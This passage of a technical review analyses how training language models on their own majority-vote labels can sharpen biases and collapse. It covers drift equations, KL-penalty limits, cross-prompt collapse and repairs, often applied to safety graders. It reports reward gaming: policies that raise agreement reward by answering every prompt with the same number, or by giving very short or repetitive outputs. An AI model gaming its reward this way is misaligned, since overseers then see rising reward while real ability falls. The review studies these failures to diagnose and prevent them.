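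The evidence from question answering is mixed. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes high agreement as informative but far from reliable. In Bahuguna's tests, the majority answer was right on 52.5% of Qwen's highest-agreement questions but only 28.6% of Llama's. Llama's majority answer was right more often on the questions where its answers agreed least. Althoubi tried giving more weight to samples in which the model seemed more confident, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset reliably beat a plain majority.

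### Hard and soft labels

When a vote splits 60/40 between "safe" and "unsafe", a hard label records only the winning verdict, "safe", while a soft label records both shares, 0.6 and 0.4. *JudgeMoE* (2026) draws the same distinction for graders that score on a scale, where the hard score is the most probable score and the soft score is the probability-weighted average.

Hard labels can badly distort a count. If a grader votes "safe" 60% of the time and "unsafe" 40% of the time on each of 100 replies, the hard labels will probably mark few replies as unsafe, or none if there are enough votes. The soft labels' "unsafe" shares will add up to about 40. Both counts could be wrong, but only the soft labels show that the grader was unsure about every reply.

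A soft label also lets a developer choose the cutoff for flagging a reply, which is no longer possible once the vote split has been reduced to a hard label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, treat the cutoff as a policy decision. A developer who is more worried about missing a dangerous reply than about blocking a harmless one might flag any reply with an "unsafe" share of at least 0.3. For the unsafe reply with ρ = 0.4, a vote of 25 would then flag it about 85% of the time, compared with 15% under the majority rule, but this cutoff would also flag more safe replies.

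However, soft labels give up the correction that makes voting attractive, because the average weight they put on the right verdict is ρ, however many votes there are. Whether hard or soft labels are more accurate depends on how heavily confident mistakes count. In the example with the minority slice and 25 votes, the average distance between label and truth is 0.085 for hard labels and 0.15 for soft ones. Squaring the distances, so that confident mistakes count for more than less confident ones, leaves hard labels at 0.085 and lowers soft labels to about 0.049.

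The soft version has done well on general preference tasks. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the mean of a grader's score distribution consistently beat the most probable score. The difference was small when the grader wrote out its reasoning first, because the probabilities tended to concentrate on one score. In one setting, dropping the written reasoning improved results by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the most probable score.

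Some evidence also comes from safety, though it concerns human disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as graders of toxicity. Common validation methods reduce people's ratings to a single correct label, and the model chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable rating.

A grader's 60/40 split, however, reflects one model's variation between runs and does not estimate how people would divide. When the model gives the same answer on every run, as Mixtral 8x7B did in the test with false apologies, a soft label is the same as a hard one.

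## How a reward for agreeing with the majority strengthens a leaning

When a majority vote sets the reward, a grader's leaning affects both the label and the model being trained. How much a mild leaning grows depends on whether the voter is also being trained and on how strongly the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its reference model. None of the theory below comes from work on safety grading, so any application to safety is an inference.

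### A frozen grader

Suppose a policy answers dosage questions in two ways, sometimes leaving out the warning and sometimes including it. A frozen grader, one that nobody is training, compares a short reply with a full one. It prefers the short reply with probability ρ, which now measures the grader's preference whether or not that preference is right. The preferred reply earns 1 and the other earns 0. On average, a short reply earns ρ and a full reply earns 1 − ρ. The difference is the reward gap:

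$$\text{gap from one verdict} = \rho - (1-\rho) = 2\rho - 1$$

If the grader compares the pair many times and the reply with more votes earns the 1, the gap depends on B, now defined as the chance that the vote favors the short reply:

$$\text{gap from a vote} = 2B - 1$$

With ρ = 0.6, one verdict gives a gap of 0.2. With 25 votes, B is about 0.85 and the gap grows to about 0.69. Slight leanings grow by the largest factor. At ρ = 0.51, 25 votes increase the gap from 0.02 to 0.08, while at ρ = 0.9 the gap can only rise from 0.8 to 1. These figures are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published results or measurements. A soft label, which rewards each reply with its share of the 25 verdicts, keeps the average gap at 0.2 when ρ = 0.6.

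The leaning can win without any vote, however. Let p be the probability that the policy writes a short reply. Its average reward from single verdicts is

$$p\rho + (1-p)(1-\rho) = (1-\rho) + p\,(2\rho-1)$$

If ρ is above ½, this rises in a straight line as p rises, so it is highest when p = 1. A policy that maximized this reward with no KL penalty would always leave out the warning, whether ρ was 0.51 or 0.99. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure toward a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. Voting makes the gap larger, so the policy moves faster toward the preferred reply. The speed matters because developers usually stop training before the reward reaches its maximum.

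### A model that votes on its own answers

The gap stays the same as the policy changes if the grader is frozen, but it changes with the policy if the policy votes on its own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes this loop in words, and for two possible answers it can be written as one equation.

Take a question whose answer is "yes" or "no", and let p be the policy's probability of "yes". The vote comes out "yes" with probability B(p), so a "yes" sample earns B(p) on average and a "no" sample earns 1 − B(p). The gap is 2B(p) − 1. Gradient training adjusts the log-odds of "yes", z = ln(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to how much the expected reward would change with z if the label stayed fixed. Since p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), the average push on the log-odds, or drift, is

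$$\frac{dz}{dt} \propto p(1-p)\,\bigl(2B(p)-1\bigr)$$

The drift is zero at p = ½, where "yes" and "no" win the vote equally often. This balance is unstable. If p rises slightly above ½, B(p) rises above ½ too, and training pushes p further up. If p falls slightly below ½, training pushes it further down.

Now suppose the label comes from outside the policy, "yes" is the right answer, and the label is right with probability q. The gap is then 2q − 1, and the drift is proportional to p(1 − p)(2q − 1), so its direction depends only on q. The table compares the calculated drift for a majority of 25 votes with that for an outside label that is right 60% of the time.

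| Current chance of the right answer | Drift from the model's own vote | Drift from the outside label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.17 | +0.05 |
| 0.45 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.60 | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| 0.90 | +0.09 | +0.02 |

Rewarding agreement with the model's own majority vote moves the model faster than rewarding agreement with this mediocre outside label, but it moves the model toward the wrong answer when its chance of answering correctly is below one half. The outside label moves it toward the right answer from any starting point.

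*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives what happens in training when an outside checker sometimes rejects good outputs and approves bad ones. The outcome depends on the rate at which the checker approves good outputs minus the rate at which it approves bad ones. If it approves 90% of good outputs and 70% of bad ones, the difference is 0.2, and training still reduces bad outputs. At zero, the policy only drifts at random, and below zero, training increases bad outputs until they dominate.

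Freezing the grader removes the feedback loop between it and the policy but keeps the grader's systematic error. If the grader gives the right verdict on a reply only 40% of the time, taking the majority of 25 votes lowers q, the probability that the label is right, to 0.15. The policy then moves toward the wrong kind of reply from any starting point.

The drift equation leaves out one detail, which is that each sample also votes on its own label. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, includes it. For three samples the exact drift on the log-odds is

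$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

At p = 0.6, counting the sample's own vote lowers the gap from 0.30 to 0.20 with three samples, but only from 0.69 to 0.67 with 25. The balance point stays at ½ in both cases. Ding also compares three ways of turning rewards into updates. With three samples, the drift is the same up to a constant factor whether training uses the raw rewards, subtracts the group average, or subtracts the average and then divides by the group's standard deviation. When training subtracts the average, all of the drift comes from two-to-one splits. The drift is strongest when p is about 0.79 and fades as the model approaches certainty, because splits become rare.

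*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar pair of equations, one for a model that learns from its own majority vote and one for a model that learns from the vote of a separately trained partner. Both equations treat all wrong answers as one answer and leave out the KL penalty. A partner that is usually right can raise a mistaken model's probability of answering correctly from below one half to above it, which the model's own votes cannot do on average. However, the partner's accuracy can change because it is also being trained, and it cannot correct the model on a question that both get wrong.

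### The sharpening theorem

The drift equation gives a direction but not a destination. He and colleagues prove where repeated training on majority votes leads for a single prompt, using the standard objective with a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the policy, y is an output, r(y) is its reward and π_ref is the reference model. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models are identical.

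The first step is to find the best policy for a reward that does not change. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. Setting the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero, with the probabilities required to sum to 1, gives

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

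So the best policy keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each one by e^(r(y)/β), then rescales them to sum to 1.

A majority-vote reward has only two values. Every output with the majority answer gets the factor e^(1/β), and every other output gets the factor 1. If the majority answer has probability p before the update, its odds afterward are

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

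He et al. then repeat the process, starting each round from the policy that the previous round produced. With β = 1, each round multiplies the majority answer's odds by e, or about 2.72. An answer that starts with probability 0.6 has odds of 1.5, which rise to about 4.1 after one round, 11.1 after two and 30.1 after three. Its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. If that answer is wrong, accuracy on the prompt falls from at most 0.40 to at most 0.03 over the three rounds.

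Real training takes one small step toward the best policy each round instead of jumping straight to it. He et al. model this by assuming that each step covers part of the distance to that policy. Under two assumptions, the probability of the majority answer still converges to 1. If every step covered the full distance, the total probability of all other answers would eventually be multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round. The final policy gives only the initial majority answer, but the different ways of reaching that answer keep their initial relative probabilities.

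The first assumption is that the majority answer never changes. This is likely if one answer starts well ahead and the vote is large, but the assumption is much less safe when p is near one half. At p = 0.6, a vote of 25 picks the less likely answer about 15% of the time, and at p = 0.51 it does so about 46% of the time. A few unlucky votes early in training could make the other answer more likely, and training would then amplify that answer instead.

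The second assumption is that training makes progress. The theorem as stated requires only that the majority answer's probability rise at every step. That is not quite enough, because the probability could keep rising but level off below 1. The proof uses the stronger condition that every step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the best policy.

He and colleagues tested both assumptions by training on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. On each problem, the same answer stayed the most frequent throughout training, starting with between 7% and 15% of the samples. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps on all four problems and reached at least 98.5% by step 50. The test supports the theorem under favorable conditions, since He and colleagues normally used only 8 samples per vote. Their normal settings also have no KL penalty, so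 e^(1/β) has no finite value and the learning rate determines how fast the share grows.

The proof holds whether or not the majority answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports a run in which nearly all the labels were wrong from the start, and the model's answers became almost unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero.

### Why the reference model matters

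He et al. include a reference model in their objective, but their repeated update replaces it with the current policy in every round, and the theorem depends on this replacement. Each round adds at most 1/β to the log-odds of the majority answer, so k rounds at that maximum add k/β, which grows without limit as k increases.

If the reference model stays fixed, the best policy has a limit. For two kinds of output, the formula for the best policy gives

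$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{\text{gap}}{\beta}$$

where p₀ is the probability under the reference model. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the log-odds at the optimum can shift by at most 1/β, however long training lasts. This cap follows directly from the formula, although He and colleagues do not state it. In the example with β = 1, a moving reference takes the answer from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97, while a fixed one stops it at 0.80.

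The same formula shows when voting by a frozen grader affects where training ends. Suppose the reference policy writes short and full replies equally often, and the grader prefers the short reply with ρ = 0.6. The table gives the share of short replies at the optimum.

| β | One verdict (gap 0.20) | 25 votes (gap 0.69) | Largest possible gap (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 67% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
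| 0.001 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

When the penalty is strong, the policy keeps much of its original variety and the vote makes a visible difference. But a single verdict is enough to make the policy nearly certain if the penalty is weak and training runs long enough.

Penalties in practice are weak. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient β of 0.001, which caps the shift in log-odds at 1,000 and so lets the odds grow by a factor of about 10⁴³⁴. An answer that started with a one-in-a-billion chance could become almost certain after a shift of about 25, so this cap has no practical effect. To keep an answer that starts at 0.6 from rising above 0.9, β would have to be at least 0.56, more than 500 times as large. A penalty that strong would hold back correct majority answers just as much as wrong ones.

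He and colleagues added a penalty of 0.005 to their majority-vote training. It delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic. The cap at that setting is 200, which is still far too high to matter. A penalty also slows training on the way to the optimum, which may explain the short delay.

With a weak penalty, the policy may even lose the variety that the sharpening theorem predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 0 and 1 when the network can't represent the ideal policy exactly. As β shrinks, any small advantage in average reward outweighs closeness to the reference model, so the best policy the network can reach may be one that repeats a few rewarded outputs. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. In safety training, the policy would lose variety within the rewarded kind of reply as well as losing the other kind.

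### How prompts affect each other

The theory so far treats each prompt separately and predicts that a model will become certain of whichever answer it first preferred on each one, right or wrong. Two findings by Shafayat and colleagues do not fit the theory.

Training on labels from the changing model led to collapse, but training stayed stable when it was repeated with fixed labels that the base model had produced by majority vote beforehand. This suggests that majority answers shifted during training, because otherwise the two sets of labels would have been nearly identical and the two runs should have ended alike.

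The collapsed model also gave nearly the same final answer to every prompt. Shafayat and colleagues explain that a model which always gives the same answer earns the maximum reward for agreement. But a model with a different fixed answer for each prompt also earns the maximum, so the reward alone can't explain why the answers converged across prompts.

Ding offers an explanation based on the parameters that prompts share. An update for one prompt also changes the model's answers to others. In Ding's simplest model, there are N prompts with two possible answers, and the log-odds of "yes" on prompt i are

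$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The term u_i is specific to that prompt. The tendency v is shared across prompts, such as a preference for a certain value or format, and λ is how strongly v affects each prompt.

Suppose half the prompts lean toward "yes" and half lean toward "no" by the same amount, so their pushes on v cancel out. Then random sampling moves v slightly toward "yes". If the answers are still uncertain, the "yes" prompts now push harder and the "no" prompts push less, so the shift grows. With three samples per vote, this happens when each prompt's probability of "yes" is between about 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, a prompt's push weakens as its answer becomes more certain, so the "yes" prompts push less after the shift, the "no" prompts push more, and the shift dies out.

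The outcome depends on whether the prompts become certain of their own answers before the shared shift overwhelms them. With more prompts, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to become certain. The shared tendency receives the combined push of all the prompts, so its growth rate doesn't depend on N. A larger training set therefore gives it more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of prompts:

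$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

Here δ is the size of the initial random shift, and a is the absolute value of each prompt's initial log-odds. F(a) is the drift at that starting point, and F* is the maximum drift, about 0.096 for three samples. Above N_c, all prompts end with the same answer, while below it each prompt mostly keeps the answer it started with.

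For example, a = 0.5 means that each prompt starts with a 62% preference for one answer, and the logarithm in the denominator is about 0.51. Estimated from Ding's simulations, the numerator is about 2.6. With λ = 0.1, the simulated threshold was 536 prompts, and the formula gives roughly 510. Doubling λ would cut the formula's result to about a quarter of that value.

In these simulations, the initial majority was right on 80% of the prompts. Above the threshold, the reward for agreement rose to nearly 1 while accuracy fell to 50%. Raising a from 0.15 to 1.1 raised the threshold from 189 prompts to 8,740. When every prompt started above 79% certainty, no answer ever switched, even in runs ten times as long.

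He and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a language model, whose training was stable on 128 or fewer problems and collapsed on 512 or more. Ding's theory explains why such a threshold exists. The similarity of the numbers does not test the theory, because Ding chose λ = 0.1 rather than measuring it in a language model.

The effect of using more samples per vote is less clear. Ding's simulated threshold rises from 548 prompts with 3 samples to 1,557 with 16, which suggests that more samples make collapse less likely. But He et al. saw collapse sooner with more samples. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while it stayed stable through one pass over the data with 8 or fewer. The single-prompt theory fits this second finding, because more votes widen the reward gap. The two results may be compatible, since Ding's threshold is a number of prompts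 and He et al. counted steps.

Ding also tested the theory on a small neural network that compared two sums of three digits. One version had a built-in symmetry that removed the shared tendency, and none of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared tendency back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared tendency can cause collapse. The theory was worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Predictions from the initial network were right about as often as always predicting collapse, and one network with almost no predicted risk collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test any pretrained language model.

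Sharing parameters can also protect a model. If becoming more certain on one prompt makes the model more certain of its existing answers on others, its answers settle sooner. In Ding's model, this effect, if strong enough, prevents collapse at any training-set size. A training term that rewards an even mix of answers across prompts also stopped the small network from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it had settled on an arbitrary rule that produced both answers equally often.

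### When wrong labels cancel out

Shared parameters can also make wrong majority labels less harmful than the single-prompt theory predicts. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that with batches of 64 to 128 mathematics problems, a prompt's own training signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. Nearly all of the change came from the other prompts in the batch.

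A single wrong label therefore does little damage. The damage depends on whether many wrong labels push the model in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the combined error grows with the square root of the number of prompts, while the useful signal grows in proportion to that number. In a large enough batch, the signal then outweighs the errors, however common they are. If the errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the useful signal, so a larger batch doesn't help.

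Wilson and colleagues found that errors in majority-vote labels were as unrelated to each other as errors from a random reward. On five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within measurement error. In one model's first batch, the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 prompts with wrong majority labels. The two updates' directions matched at every checkpoint examined, but training on correct answers still ended with better majority accuracy on new problems.

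Ding's work and that of Wilson and colleagues rest on different assumptions about what prompts have in common. Ding's simplest model includes a shared tendency toward one answer but no shared skill that would improve many answers at once. In the language models that Wilson and colleagues measured, correct answers to different problems pulled the model in a common direction, but wrong labels did not.

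A safety grader's leaning is more likely to produce related errors. Most of the graders tested by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant preferred responses with a false apology, and a bias like that would push the policy the same way on many prompts. Wilson and colleagues compared random and related errors on mathematics. Flipping up to 30% of the correct labels at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same fraction by a rule based on response length destroyed it. Rewards that favored one kind of response on every prompt, including rewards from a learned reward model, also did measurably worse than majority votes.

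Grading with only two verdicts may be especially prone to the collapse that Ding describes. Different mathematics problems have different answers, so a tendency toward one number raises agreement only if the model gives up its answers to most problems. In safety grading, "safe" is already a common verdict, so a slight general tendency toward it can raise agreement on all the uncertain items. This is an inference from the form of the theory, and neither Ding nor Wilson and colleagues measured it on a safety grader.

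## What happened when models were trained on their own majority answers

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can train a model on its own majority answers and use the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Most of the models were small, at 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. None of the experiments concerned safety.

### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems: 919 from past AIME competitions, 12,000 from a collection called MATH, and 17,398 from DAPO, which draws mostly on a competition training site. Each step used 16 problems, with 32 rollouts per problem. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with true answers as the reward. They tested every run on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the easier AMC, none of which were used in training.

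At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the base model's accuracy on all three training sets. With the AIME and MATH problems, it did about as well as training on true answers. With DAPO, the two runs improved at a similar rate at first, but the majority-vote run peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached. It then declined while the other run kept improving.

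As accuracy fell, the reward jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the base model. By step 1,200 the model was answering every prompt with a few unrelated words followed by the number 1. Agreement improved just as the model stopped solving problems, and without true answers the researchers would have seen only the improvement. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model from a newer series, collapsed on DAPO too.

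A model can start giving wrong final answers while it still reasons correctly. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on plain majority votes that worked through a fraction problem, correctly reached 142, and then gave 0 as its final answer. The vote counts only final answers, so the reward is the same whether or not the answer follows from the reasoning. By the same logic, a safety grader trained this way could describe a danger accurately and still return "safe", though nobody has tested this here.

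### Other rewards, settings and models

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the KL penalty and the number of updates per batch. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. When they split each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps, because the later updates used rewards from an older version of the policy. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

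They also compared the vote with four rewards based on the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to tokens. He et al. describe a rise and fall in accuracy with all five, but the models failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability.
- Two rewards for low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token, produced repeated text, because repetition is easy to predict.
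- The majority vote and "self-certainty", which measures how far the token probabilities are from uniform, degraded most slowly. Self-certainty stayed stable in several settings, but it also improved the model less.

The timing of collapse depended heavily on the starting model. Under the majority-vote reward, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. A Qwen model of the same size, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run. Larger models collapsed sooner than smaller ones in both pairs that He and colleagues compared. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy rewards, but two pairs are too few to establish this.

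He et al. define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. By then almost every sample matches a wrong label, so there are almost no "Lucky Hits", which Zuo et al. found at the start of training, when scattered wrong answers differed from the wrong label and correctly got no reward.

### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems to see whether training corrects errors or only strengthens existing answers. The reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens. Because this reward is based on entropy rather than a vote, the experiment is only indirect evidence about majority voting.

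Over 100 rounds of training, the model's default answer, which it gives when it always chooses the most likely next token, changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the default answer it had started with, whether right or wrong. On the two problems that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even though the default answer was wrong, so training pulled the model toward the correct sample.

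He and colleagues' test with actual majority votes, which the previous section described, points the same way but covered only four problems.

### Evidence of real gains

Zuo and colleagues reported large gains from training a model directly on unlabeled test questions, and other researchers have since obtained similar results. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four models and averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 17% to 37% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 34% to 42% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 19% to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 48% to 58% for Qwen3-8B.

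Some of these gains exceed what sharpening alone could produce. If training only made a model certain of its initial majority answer on each problem, the trained model could be no more accurate than the base model's majority vote. He and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the original method, compared the two. They found the following accuracy:

| Model | Base model, majority of 1,024 samples | After training, average single answer |
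|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

The test was probably AMC, not AIME 2024 as He et al. say, because the smaller model's result is almost identical to Wang and colleagues' AMC result for the same model and method. On either test, the trained models must have correctly answered some problems that the initial majority got wrong.

Training on a small set of problems also avoids collapse. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, the runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable. With 32 problems, the samples soon agreed almost completely, and accuracy remained high. Training on the 40 AMC problems also improved accuracy on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, although the model settled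 on a single answer to nearly every one.

Shafayat et al. suggest that a small training set is safer because the model soon gives the same answer each time it attempts a given problem. All rollouts for that problem then earn the same reward, which leaves no signal to learn from. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model is still uncertain, and the model can easily raise agreement on these by giving one answer to every problem.

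He et al. propose that small training sets cause only local changes in the model. As evidence, they report a KL divergence from the base model of 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A doubling is a fairly small difference to explain why only one run collapses. Ding's theory, in which each problem's answer must settle before a shared tendency takes over, would also predict that small sets are safer.

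Training can help even when nearly all the labels are wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of training, none of the majority labels was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC improved. In a related test with the entropy reward, they trained separately on six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Each time, the model's answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same two problems had changed from wrong to right in the study of 25, so the model was evidently close to solving them already.

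### How gains and collapse can both occur

Large gains mostly appear early in training or on small training sets, while collapses mostly appear when training continues on a large set. Shafayat and colleagues observed both a gain and a collapse in the same run on DAPO.

The reported gains are also averages over many problems. A model can become more certain of a wrong answer to one problem while an update from another problem improves its general method. This is plausible because Wilson and colleagues found that most of the change on a problem comes from the other problems in the batch. The sharpening theorem treats each prompt separately, so it does not cover transfer between problems.

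Part of the early gain may come from learning the expected answer format rather than from better mathematical skill. He and colleagues cite earlier research for this explanation, and Zhang and colleagues' results fit it. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 28% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K but 72% on the harder MATH500. After majority-vote training on MATH, it scored 90% and 80%. Since the model could already solve most of the harder problems, it probably did not need to learn grade-school arithmetic.

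These gains may not carry over to safety verdicts. Learning to give a clear verdict in the right format could help a safety grader at first, as it does in mathematics. But if the grader's errors are related, what it learns from one item is less likely to help it with others, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Repairs that use the model's own samples

Most proposed fixes change how the votes produce a reward without adding trusted answers. They can correct votes that went wrong by chance, and some can slow the feedback loop between the model and its labels. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, these fixes can correct it only if the model's outputs contain some other sign of the right answer.

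The fixed labels that kept Shafayat and colleagues' training stable performed about as well as updated labels, but they preserved every error in the base model's votes.

Fixed labels may protect a model only if training keeps drawing new samples. He et al. drew eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, calculated the labels once, and then updated the model 1,024 times using those same answers. Agreement with the labels reached 100%, while accuracy on three other test sets fell to zero.

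**Easier problems.** Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. They selected these problems in two ways: by how often the base model was right, which requires true answers, and by vote share, which does not. Either way, the model completed three passes without collapsing and reached about the accuracy that true answers gave on the full set. The reward quickly rose to around 0.9, which left little to gain from further agreement. They warn that longer training could still cause collapse. Selecting by vote share works if widely shared answers are usually right, and it would keep any item that a safety grader consistently gets wrong.

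**Paraphrased questions.** Zhang and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, reword each question. The majority answer to the original then became the label for answers to the reworded question, and the other way round. If y is the majority answer to the original and y′ the majority answer to the rewording, the rewards are

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = y'], \qquad r'_i = \mathbf{1}[a'_i = y]$$

where aᵢ is an answer to the original and a′ᵢ an answer to the rewording. An answer that depends on one particular wording now tends to lose its reward. Training with these rewards stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO, perhaps because a model that gives one answer to everything also gives it to both wordings.

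It is also unclear how much exchanging labels adds. After training on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 89.8% on GSM8K with plain voting and 93.7% with exchanged labels. It scored 93.5% when the researchers only added the reworded questions to the training set, so the extra questions probably account for most of that gain. Exchanging labels made more difference for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, raising its accuracy on MATH500 from 48.0% to 50.2%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the method did worse on average than plain majority voting for both Qwen3 models.

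Paraphrasing might help safety graders more, because Weng and colleagues found that rewording a safety policy can change a grader's verdict. It would not help with a bias that persists across wordings.

**A slower teacher.** In another version of Zhang and colleagues' method, the votes come from a "teacher", a running average of the policy's past parameters. At each step the teacher becomes

$$\text{teacher}_k = \alpha\,\text{teacher}_{k-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{policy}_k$$

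with α rising from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. If the policy stood still, the teacher would need about 69 steps to close half the gap at the first value and about 6,900 at the second. By the end of training, the teacher is therefore almost frozen. A sudden change in the policy can't immediately change its own labels.

This version stayed stable on both MATH and DAPO. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

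| Source of the reward | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Plain majority vote | 78.6% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Labels exchanged between paraphrases | 78.4% | 51.2% | 11.9% |
| Slower teacher's majority vote | 80.6% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| True answers | 86.6% | 61.8% | 24.6% |

Training with the slower teacher beats plain voting on all three tests, but training on true answers is still clearly better. When Zhang and colleagues froze the teacher, the accuracy of its labels barely changed, whereas a teacher that followed the policy produced more accurate labels over time. This advantage depends on the policy improving, because the teacher would also follow a policy that was slowly getting worse. The published training curves cover only about 300 steps, so they do not rule out a later collapse.

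**Confidence weighting.** Wang and colleagues' method, SCOPE, gives more weight to votes from responses whose reasoning the model generated with more confidence. It measures how concentrated the token probabilities are in each step of the reasoning and averages over the steps. If cᵢ is the result for response i, the label is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Under SCOPE's weighting, two votes with a weight of 16 each would beat three with a weight of 10 each. SCOPE also divides the responses into subgroups and draws a separate label for each subgroup by resampling. This sometimes lets a less popular answer earn a reward, which preserves some variety.

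For Qwen3-8B, SCOPE raised average accuracy from 58.2% with plain voting to 62.2%. On AIME 2024, SCOPE scored 52.7%, compared with 47.1% for plain voting. Removing either the confidence weights or the subgroups lowered SCOPE's score to about 48%, so most of the gain required both, although the test has only 30 problems. In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the share of correct labels rose from 25.4% to 30.7%, so more than two-thirds were still wrong.

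Weighting votes by confidence can correct a wrong majority if the model is more confident when it is right. But in Althoubi's tests, on models that were not being trained, no such weighting reliably beat a plain majority vote. If a safety grader is confidently lenient, the weights would strengthen the wrong verdict.

**Caution on split votes.** *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method, PC-Dr.DPO, that makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It trains on pairs of responses, one that matches the majority label and one that does not. Let ν be the probability with which the current policy, compared with the reference model, already favors the matching response. Within each prompt, a pair's weight and its push on the policy are

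$$w \propto \nu^{1/t}, \qquad \text{push} \propto w(1-\nu)$$

where t is lower when the vote is more evenly split. A low t puts most of the weight on pairs that the policy already ranks as the label says, and those pairs have little left to teach it. For two pairs with ν at 0.8 and 0.4, the combined push is about 0.33 when t is 1 and 0.22 when t is 0.25.

PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test set. It deals only with sampling noise, so it treats a wrong answer as a reliable label if every sample agrees on it. It would also treat a "safe" label as reliable if a safety grader gave that label to a dangerous reply every time.

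### Repairs that bring in outside evidence

Other repairs use information from outside the model's votes. Some take it from other models, which raises the separate problem of shared errors. The repairs tested in mathematics use a few true answers or a procedure for checking whether an answer is correct.

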